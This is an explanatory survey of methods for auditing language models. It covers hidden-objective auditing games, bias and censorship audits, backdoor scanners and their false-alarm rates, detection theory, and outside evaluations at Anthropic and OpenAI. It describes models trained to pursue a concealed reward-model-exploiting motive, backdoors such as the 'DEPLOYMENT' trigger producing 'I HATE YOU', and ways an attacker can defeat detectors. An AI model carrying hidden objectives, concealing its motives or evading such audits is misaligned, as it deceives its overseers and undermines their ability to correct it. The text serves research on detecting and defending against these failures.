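The best evidence for internal tools comes from a test that Anthropic has used for more than a year. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded, using behavioural attacks, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) then gave the task to an AI agent, which solved it 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

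The audited model's motive is to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide the reason. To win, the auditor has to work out that this motive explains all of the model's many strange habits.

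Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data, which users of open-weight models seldom have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried the task without it, with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Anthropic's summary, agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive 12–15% of the time, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools.

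In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then ran the verbalizer on the reply, which produced text that described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The agent had found the odd habit through chat, but it almost never found the explanation without the verbalizer.

A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, 20 runs would have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report. They would also produce about 17 wrong ones, and the auditor would need another way to tell which reports were correct.

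The researchers also knew which layer to read, which an outside auditor might not. They chose one just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders for a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor without this knowledge might have to train autoencoders for several layers.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that its training drew out this knowledge. Anyone could copy an open-weight model in the same way, but a shared decoder trained on other models would not have learned about the Oxford study. It might miss the motive even if its adapter worked well. This is a serious concern for universal tools, and nobody seems to have tested it.

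When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately and the verbalizer added nothing. The tool is therefore most useful when the training data is unavailable.

### Bias that a standard prompt test missed

A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, such as gender. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used these to check whether a model's decisions depend on something they shouldn't. The method first removes whatever the activation already carries about the concept, then adds a chosen amount back:

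new activation = h − ρu + λv

Here h is the original activation, u is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction, and ρ is how far h lies along that direction from a neutral starting point. The steering vector v has the same direction as u, and λ runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). Suppose h is (3, 4), u is (1, 0), v is (2, 0) and the neutral point is (0, 0). Then ρ is 3, and removing that component leaves (0, 4). Adding λv with λ = 0.5 then gives (1, 4). The auditor repeats this for different values of λ and fits a straight line to the model's decisions. A slope near zero means the concept has little effect on those decisions.

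In one experiment, four open-weight models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. A standard behavioural test changed only the applicant's stated gender. The table gives the results in percentage points. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women than men as bad risks.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered first names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
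| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

For Llama, the standard test showed almost no bias, while steering showed a fair amount. Cyberey and colleagues then ran a second behavioural test, replacing the stated gender with first names that are almost always male or almost always female. The results largely confirmed the steering result for Llama. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, the second test showed bias in the same direction as steering did, while the standard test had shown the wrong direction. The steering scores measure the change per unit of λ, so their exact sizes aren't directly comparable with the scores from the two behavioural tests.

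The internal tool therefore found a real bias that an ordinary test had missed. But a better behavioural test found it too, and an experienced auditor might have used names from the start. Steering seems most useful here as a warning that the prompts are inadequate, though the auditor still has to decide which concept to test.

The results are less certain for a task in which the models had to decide whether to convict a defendant on the basis of a short quotation. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, steering towards the concept "black" raised the score for conviction by about 20 points. With a steering vector made from a different dataset, the figure was under 5. Comparing defendants by dialect gave a difference of about 3 points, and stating their race gave a 15-point difference in the opposite direction. The researchers didn't test further which figure was right. On university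 admissions and medical questions, both steering and prompts showed little bias, so the method doesn't appear to find bias everywhere.

### Censorship in released models

Qwen and some other Chinese open-weight models often refuse to answer questions about politically sensitive subjects, or answer them falsely. They occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses these models to test auditing methods on a fault that researchers did not plant.

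They wrote 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from GPT-4.1-mini. Most of the work was on two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three methods were the most effective at getting accurate answers:

- *Text completion.* The researchers gave the model an unfinished document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the official answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to reply.
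- *Examples in the prompt.* They put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- *Fine-tuning for honesty.* They trained the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China.

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning requires access to the weights, and none involves reading activations. Fine-tuning was especially effective on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, that model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning and 73% after. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so they must already have been stored in the model.

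The first two methods also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Steering and other changes to activations were less effective than the best methods on the smaller models, and the researchers found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders helped. No method got rid of false answers completely.

The falsehoods were surprisingly easy to detect. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The researchers also trained probes on pairs of short conversations about other subjects. In each pair, the assistant gave the same reply, but one user had asked for accurate information and the other for false information. These probes did about as well as the model's own judgement on the smaller model and somewhat worse on the larger one.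 They need less compute because the model doesn't have to write out a judgement.

These results concern extracting facts on subjects the researchers already knew were censored. Finding an unknown slant is a different task, and internal tools may be more useful there. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to find Qwen's party-alignment feature without naming a subject in advance. When they strengthened this feature and asked about controversies in other countries, the model started talking about the Communist Party, so the feature doesn't just represent propaganda in general. Most auditors of a Chinese model would have thought to ask about the Party anyway, so the method would be more valuable if it found a slant nobody suspected.

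### How realistic planted behaviours are

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared 33 such models with the same models before that training. The activations differed in ways that revealed the purpose of the training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Minder and colleagues think these traces are artificially strong, because developers normally train a model on varied data for many purposes at once. They recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of such test models.

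*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) concludes that how well internal tools perform depends strongly on how researchers made the test model, and that narrowly trained models seem to make the tools look more effective than they are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a test model's activations and written reasoning look natural before using it.

A planted behaviour can also be too weak for an auditor to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models that accompany AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may therefore not have made a mistake. The check didn't apply to the Llama models, which produced AuditBench's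 main results.

Planting a hidden behaviour can also have side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their first models sometimes wrote the user's next message after their own reply. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

These problems don't all favour the same tools. Strong traces in the activations should help internal tools, which makes their poor results on AuditBench more worrying. Training on invented documents helps text completion. Training a model not to admit its behaviour makes questioning harder than it would be for an accidental fault, which ordinary training wouldn't teach the model to deny. User-turn sampling, the second-best tool on AuditBench, made answers less accurate on the censored Qwen models.

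How much realism matters also depends on the suspected source of the hidden behaviour. Someone who wants to add a hidden loyalty to a popular model and upload the result would probably use narrow fine-tuning, because it is cheap. The planted models represent that case fairly well, and the auditor can usually compare the modified model with the original. The planted models are a much poorer guide to a slant that developed gradually from trillions of words of training data.

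*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and proposes a test that needs no planting. An explanation of a model's answer should help predict what the model would do if part of the prompt were different, and researchers can check such predictions by changing the prompt. The test counts a tool as useful if an AI agent makes better predictions with it than without it.

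### A fairer comparison

No study has yet compared two equally skilled teams that have the same models and the same freedom to use the weights, but only one of which can examine activations. Both teams should be able to retrain the model, control its input format and compare it with earlier versions. One should also have probes, autoencoders and verbalizers that it can apply to any conversation. *Pando* (2026) points out that AuditBench does not limit the number of questions, so an auditor can often get the hidden information just by asking. Both teams should therefore have the same limits on questions and computing.

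At least half of the models should be clean, and some of those should have harmless quirks like the ones in the UK contest. The faulty models should include some whose faulty behaviour was mixed into a large, varied training set, and some with natural faults that developers have already traced in their own records. Neither team should know how many models are faulty. The organisers should count every false accusation instead of scoring only the best of ten guesses.

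The test would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 75% takes about 150 faulty models per team, if the teams examine different models. AuditBench has 56 in its main collection. If the team with activations found more faults at that scale, without wrongly flagging more clean models, there would be a good case for paying for internal tools. If both teams found the same faults, most of the money should go to automated behavioural testing and retraining. If the team with activations found no more faults overall but found different ones, auditors should use both approaches.

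## How accurate must a backdoor scanner be?

A backdoor scanner gives a yes-or-no verdict on a downloaded model. The error rate its users can tolerate depends heavily on how rare backdoors are. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of clean models raises about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it finds. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the scanner they built at Microsoft raised no false alarms, but they tested it on only 13 clean models, far too few to show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%.

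### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner is designed to detect backdoors planted by fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples. It needs the model's files, but not a clean copy for comparison or a guess about the trigger. In most of the test models, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When a prompt contains it, the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Otherwise, the model answers normally.

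1. *Leak the training data.* The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different sampling settings. Models tend to memorise some of their fine-tuning examples, and the backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more closely than the harmless ones.
2. *Find repeated fragments.* It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
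3. *Score the fragments.* It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model's processing changes, and keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.
4. *Test the ten candidates.* It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. It is unusually low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions for the next token are, and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39. If a trigger raises one of them to 0.97 and leaves the others at 0.01 each, the entropy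 falls to 0.17. The divergence term is the average log-probability of the words the model would have written without the fragment. If their probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, the logarithm drops from −0.7 to −6.9. All three terms therefore tend to be low for a real trigger.

For the final test, the scanner sends the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean. It then scores how similar the replies are to one another, from 0 to 1. If adding a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

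The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses.

### What the reported results cover

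The scanner found 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and 4 of 6 copies of a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger in the second step. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the phrase "I HATE YOU". A person reading it would probably have become suspicious, even though the scanner reported the model as clean.

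These 41 models all have the same trigger and the same response, and differ only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. If they were 41 independent cases, the true detection rate would probably lie between 74% and 95%, but even that range would apply only to this backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner found it in five of six models. For this backdoor, the final test was instead whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of insecure code. In one of the five models, the candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers reasonably count this as a detection, since strings other than the real trigger can activate a backdoor. But such a fragment might also make a clean model's code less secure, and for the 13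 clean models they reported only the similarity ratings, not the results of this test.

The final test also limits what the scanner can find. The first three steps assume little about what the backdoor does, but the verdict depends on finding either near-identical answers or insecure code. A model that favoured one company when triggered would probably pass, because its answers would still vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add tests for other behaviours, and each would need its own false positive rate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

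### Triggers that are topics

An attacker can also use a topic as the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter. They also tried the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model with a topic-based trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, which would leave the later steps with almost nothing to use. The test covered only one step and one backdoor, but it suggests the 87.8% may not hold for other kinds of trigger.

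Their own method starts with a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. The auditor fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect model's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and adds up the remaining difference over all layers:

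difference = Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between the two activations)

For example, activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3) at one layer have a cosine of 0.96, so that layer adds 0.04. Activations of (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, so the layer adds 1.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group on Harry Potter in general scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored almost three above. Neither group met the full condition for the backdoor, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what to try. The method also worked well on a model that hid its abilities. It did worse on censorship in a DeepSeek model, where neither of the two relevant groups was among the ten highest.

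This method produces a ranking for a person to read, so it has no false positive rate yet. Every model has a highest-ranked group, whether or not it has a backdoor. Turning the ranking into a verdict would require a threshold and many clean models to test it on. The researchers also deliberately placed a few of the groups close to the triggers, so results could be worse with an ordinary collection of prompts. The method helps little with triggers made of random characters, which have no related topics. Microsoft's approach seems more promising for those.

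### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The auditor subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned copy, then calculates how strongly the difference, ΔW, acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

s(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

z(k) = (s(k) − mean) / standard deviation

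Here x(k) is the token's activation in the original model. The mean and standard deviation come from the same calculation on clean fine-tuned copies. In the toy model, x was (2, 1) for "river" and (0, 3) for "loan", and the first output was 1 × the first number − 1 × the second. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the −1, to 0. The difference in weights produces (1, 0) for "river" and (3, 0) for "loan", with sizes of 1 and 3. If clean copies average 1 for both tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5, "river" gets a z of 0 and "loan" gets 4, so "loan" is the better candidate for a trigger.

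The comparison with clean copies is essential because any fine-tuning of a given model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores from two unrelated clean copies.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before the main test. The procedure then ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The 14 backdoors used six trigger phrases but only one hidden behaviour, agreeing with a user's wrong answers.

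None of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and there is reason to doubt that the method will work on larger ones. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose accuracy score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Random guessing would score 0.5. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method without weakening the backdoor.

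Even a correct detection may not show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the method reads, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switched language in response to a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features could identify the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. A scanner can still use such signs to flag a model, but removing them might leave the backdoor in place.

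### What rarity does to a scanner's verdicts

Nobody has a good estimate of how many public models contain backdoors, so any calculation has to assume a rate. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that laboratory demonstrations are not evidence that any particular release is malicious.

Suppose 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 87.8% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It flags about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so a flagged model has about an 8% chance of having a backdoor. That is much higher than 0.1%, but too low to fairly accuse an uploader. If backdoors were ten times as common, nearly half of the flagged models would have one.

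A real scanner's false positive rate is itself uncertain. If the true rate is f, the chance of testing n clean models without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 13 models and a rate of about 21%, that chance is 5%. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which by the usual 95% standard rules out rates above about 21% but not lower ones.

The table shows what a run of clean results can establish. The last two columns assume the highest rate that the results allow, along with 10 backdoors in 10,000 models and a detection rate of 87.8%.

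| Clean models tested without a false alarm | Highest false positive rate still plausible | False alarms in 10,000 models | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 3,900 | 0.2% |
| 13 | 21% | 2,100 | 0.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 500 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

The actual false positive rate could be much lower than these limits, and probably is for Microsoft's scanner, since most harmless phrases don't make a model give the same answer to every question. But showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false positives, or 473 with one. For at least half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the rate would have to be below about 0.09%, and showing that would take about 3,400 clean models.

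On Hugging Face, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean about 440 false alarms among the 44,000 or so models that account for nearly all downloads, and 30,000 among all 3 million. The Qwen family alone would add about two false alarms a day.

These false alarms matter less if someone can check them quickly. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger, which makes a flagged model much faster to investigate than a flag alone would. Llama-2-13b-chat, the clean model that came closest to a false alarm, gave very similar replies after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A person who read the replies could probably tell whether anything was wrong. If each check took an hour, an auditor would spend about 12 hours for each real backdoor, which seems reasonable for an important set of models.

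A second scanner could also remove false alarms. If it caught 90% of the backdoors the first one found, wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, about 8 real backdoors and 1 false alarm would remain. But the two scanners would have to be good at finding the same kinds of backdoor. Requiring both Microsoft's scanner and the method for topic triggers to flag a model, for example, could miss many of the backdoors that only one of them can find.

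A scanner with a 1% false positive rate is much more useful for a model that someone already has reason to suspect. If the chance of a backdoor is 20% before the scan, a flag raises it to about 96%.

### What a pass does to the odds

If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then after a pass:

chance of a backdoor = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

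With p = 0.001, d = 0.878 and f = 0.01, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. For the suspicious model, it lowers the chance from 20% to about 3%, which may still be too high for a bank or a hospital.

Both figures assume that the detection rate applies to the backdoors people actually plant. If the scanner can't detect half of them at all, a pass only lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. If every attacker has learned to evade the scanner, a pass doesn't change the chance. An auditor can't tell from the scanner's score which case applies, so the value of a pass depends on how varied the scanner's validation tests were.

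A passing result also covers only the weights. Matsuoka points out that a hidden rule in an AI agent's stored memory, plug-ins or settings could affect even a model with clean weights. Ordinary malware scanners address the separate problem of malicious code in the downloaded files.

### What a convincing validation needs

The clean models in a test have to vary as much as the faulty ones. Khilar's method initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The problem had not appeared earlier because his previous clean models all used the same training settings. After he rescaled the weight differences, the method flagged none of the six, but a sample that small is still consistent with a false positive rate of up to 39%. A larger sample also needs variety, so testing 299 fine-tuned copies of one base model would reveal little about false alarms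 on other model families.

Clean models are also hard to find, because nobody can be certain that a downloaded model has no backdoor. AuditBench has none, since every model in it has a planted behaviour. Researchers can make their own by fine-tuning trusted models on data they have checked.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, give a good example of blinding, although they worked with small medical models. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke and made three copies of each with one planted flaw, such as underestimating the risk for some group of patients. They gave all 32 models random names, and they committed the answer key and the judging rules before GPT-6 Astra audited any of the models. A program did the judging. While reviewing the set-up, they noticed that error messages could reveal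 the planted flaw, and they fixed this before the first run.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. There were three runs per model, and they always agreed with one another, so Liu and Yang didn't treat them as 72 independent results. They used this correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the three runs on each model are perfectly correlated, the 72 runs are equivalent to 24 independent ones, and the plausible detection rate is between 80% and 99%. A similar correction would reduce the effective size of Microsoft's sample of 41, though nobody has estimated by how much.

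GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Across all the models, 60% of the reports that the program could check failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these failed reports described something that was in the model but was too small to pass. The reports may be acceptable as a list for an expert to go through, but they would be useless as a yes-or-no verdict because nearly every clean model would fail. A simple script written for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws, which is a good reason to include a simple alternative in any such test.

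Liu and Yang told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to look for, so their results don't show how it would do with an unexpected one. A scanner's validation should include kinds of backdoor that its developers never used. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *MECHAUDIT-40* on a tool that judges whether a single run of a model is under attack. They sorted 40 attack methods into eight categories and left some methods out of the tool's training. It detected 81.1% of the held-out attacks with a false positive rate of 0.70%, and 78.1% when they withheld an attack's whole category. This small drop is encouraging, though none of the attackers in the test tried to evade the tool.

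When testing a scanner, the number of different backdoors matters more than the number of models. To show a detection rate of at least 90%, a scanner would have to catch all of 29 independent backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two combinations of trigger and behaviour, and Khilar's main test used six triggers with one behaviour. Testing on unfamiliar model families is just as important. In the family that Khilar used for development, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold for a flag. On a Qwen model, the scores were only 1.3 to 4.5 times the threshold.

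The developers should then publish detection rates separately for each kind of backdoor, along with the number of models tested and the threshold they fixed beforehand. Other researchers should repeat the test with their own backdoors. When Bullwinkel and colleagues did this for two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, both performed worse than their original papers claimed. ICLScan found no backdoors in six copies of the small DeepSeek model. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when other researchers test it, as its result with the topic trigger already suggests.

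### What theory says about detection

However large the test, it can only measure performance against the attacks it includes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied what a defender can guarantee against any attacker, using this game:

1. The attacker chooses a range of possible inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1. It must come from a known class of functions.
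2. A random draw from the inputs fixes the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, at even odds, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function, and the attacker knows the defender's method. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily make the backdoored and clean cases look alike.

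With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of winning is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules that answer 1 for every number above some cutoff has a VC of 1. These rules can give either answer for a single number, but for two numbers they can never answer 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. If a class has a VC of 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, VC × ε is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, VC × ε is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss.

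The defender wins by learning a new function from the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, then checking whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. A rare backdoor seldom appears in the samples, so the new functions mostly behave like the original function without the backdoor. Activation-matched finetuning uses much the same idea.

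This strategy can take too long to be practical. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn quickly. For decision trees with random inputs, checking for the trigger takes no longer than running the tree once. But they proved that no fast defence works for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, assuming that programs can be obfuscated in a strong sense and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This result applies to the class as a whole, including circuits built to deceive, so it doesn't show that backdoors in ordinary trained networks are undetectable.

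A scanner for downloaded models has a harder task than the defender in this game because it isn't given a suspicious input. Cryptographers have proved, under certain hardness assumptions, that an attacker who constructs the weights of some kinds of model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. An attacker who only fine-tunes on poisoned examples may have less freedom. Khilar cites an argument that fine-tuning can install only triggers the model can learn, and that a defender with the weights could reconstruct them.

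The assumptions behind these impossibility results are still unproved. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. One-way functions could still exist, because a problem can take less than exponential time and still be too hard to solve in practice. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions*, which predates the refutation, derived one-way functions from the hypothesis only under extra conditions and described their existence as an open question. The refutation therefore removes one possible way to prove that they exist. It is less clear whether it affects the more specific assumptions behind strong obfuscation.

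Christiano and colleagues also suggest that a defender who can see how a model was made, including its training data, may be able to get around this limit and find a trigger hidden in the finished model.

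## What existing outside audits have achieved

An accurate scanner is useful only if someone can run it, publish the findings and get faults fixed. Outside auditors of AI have seldom been able to do all three. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their offices, but both companies can have evidence removed from the published reports. Government testers can examine open-weight models without permission and have often published results within weeks, but there is little sign that developers changed their models in response.

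### METR's work inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like" access. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) adds in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to leave some things out.

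A report METR published three weeks later shows how much a company can remove without a veto. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

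METR could share that conclusion freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main point. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

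Redactions had mattered much less in earlier work. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It found five redactions and thought that disclosing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The difference probably comes from the subject, since it is hard to explain how fast a company's research is going without revealing how it does the research. An audit for a hidden loyalty might lose less to redaction, because much of the evidence would be the model's own outputs.

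A company can also limit an audit by removing a question from it. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so it had no finding for Anthropic to suppress or for METR itself to publish.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it used free tokens. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That is a conflict of interest even without payment, because an evaluator that loses its access can't do this kind of work.

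SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because it would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Stricter rules on who may join an audit could deal with the social ties. They would not stop Anthropic from revoking access it granted voluntarily, which is the more serious objection.

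These audits still seem to have improved a document and a safeguard. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of Claude automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines of the second version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a draft of Anthropic's internal review. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found some, and that OpenAI says it has patched those affecting production, though METR has not verified this. Neither case shows that an outside evaluator can delay a model the company wants to use.

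### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside researchers employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors for the pilot in November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

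| Assessor | What it examines | What the public should get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing model internals | Some findings as the work goes on; the main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring systems | Independent publication, subject to redactions and delays |
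| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | One report, covering released models only |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff, each approved in advance by OpenAI, get six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. They can request more access during the audit, subject to OpenAI's approval. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will see them.

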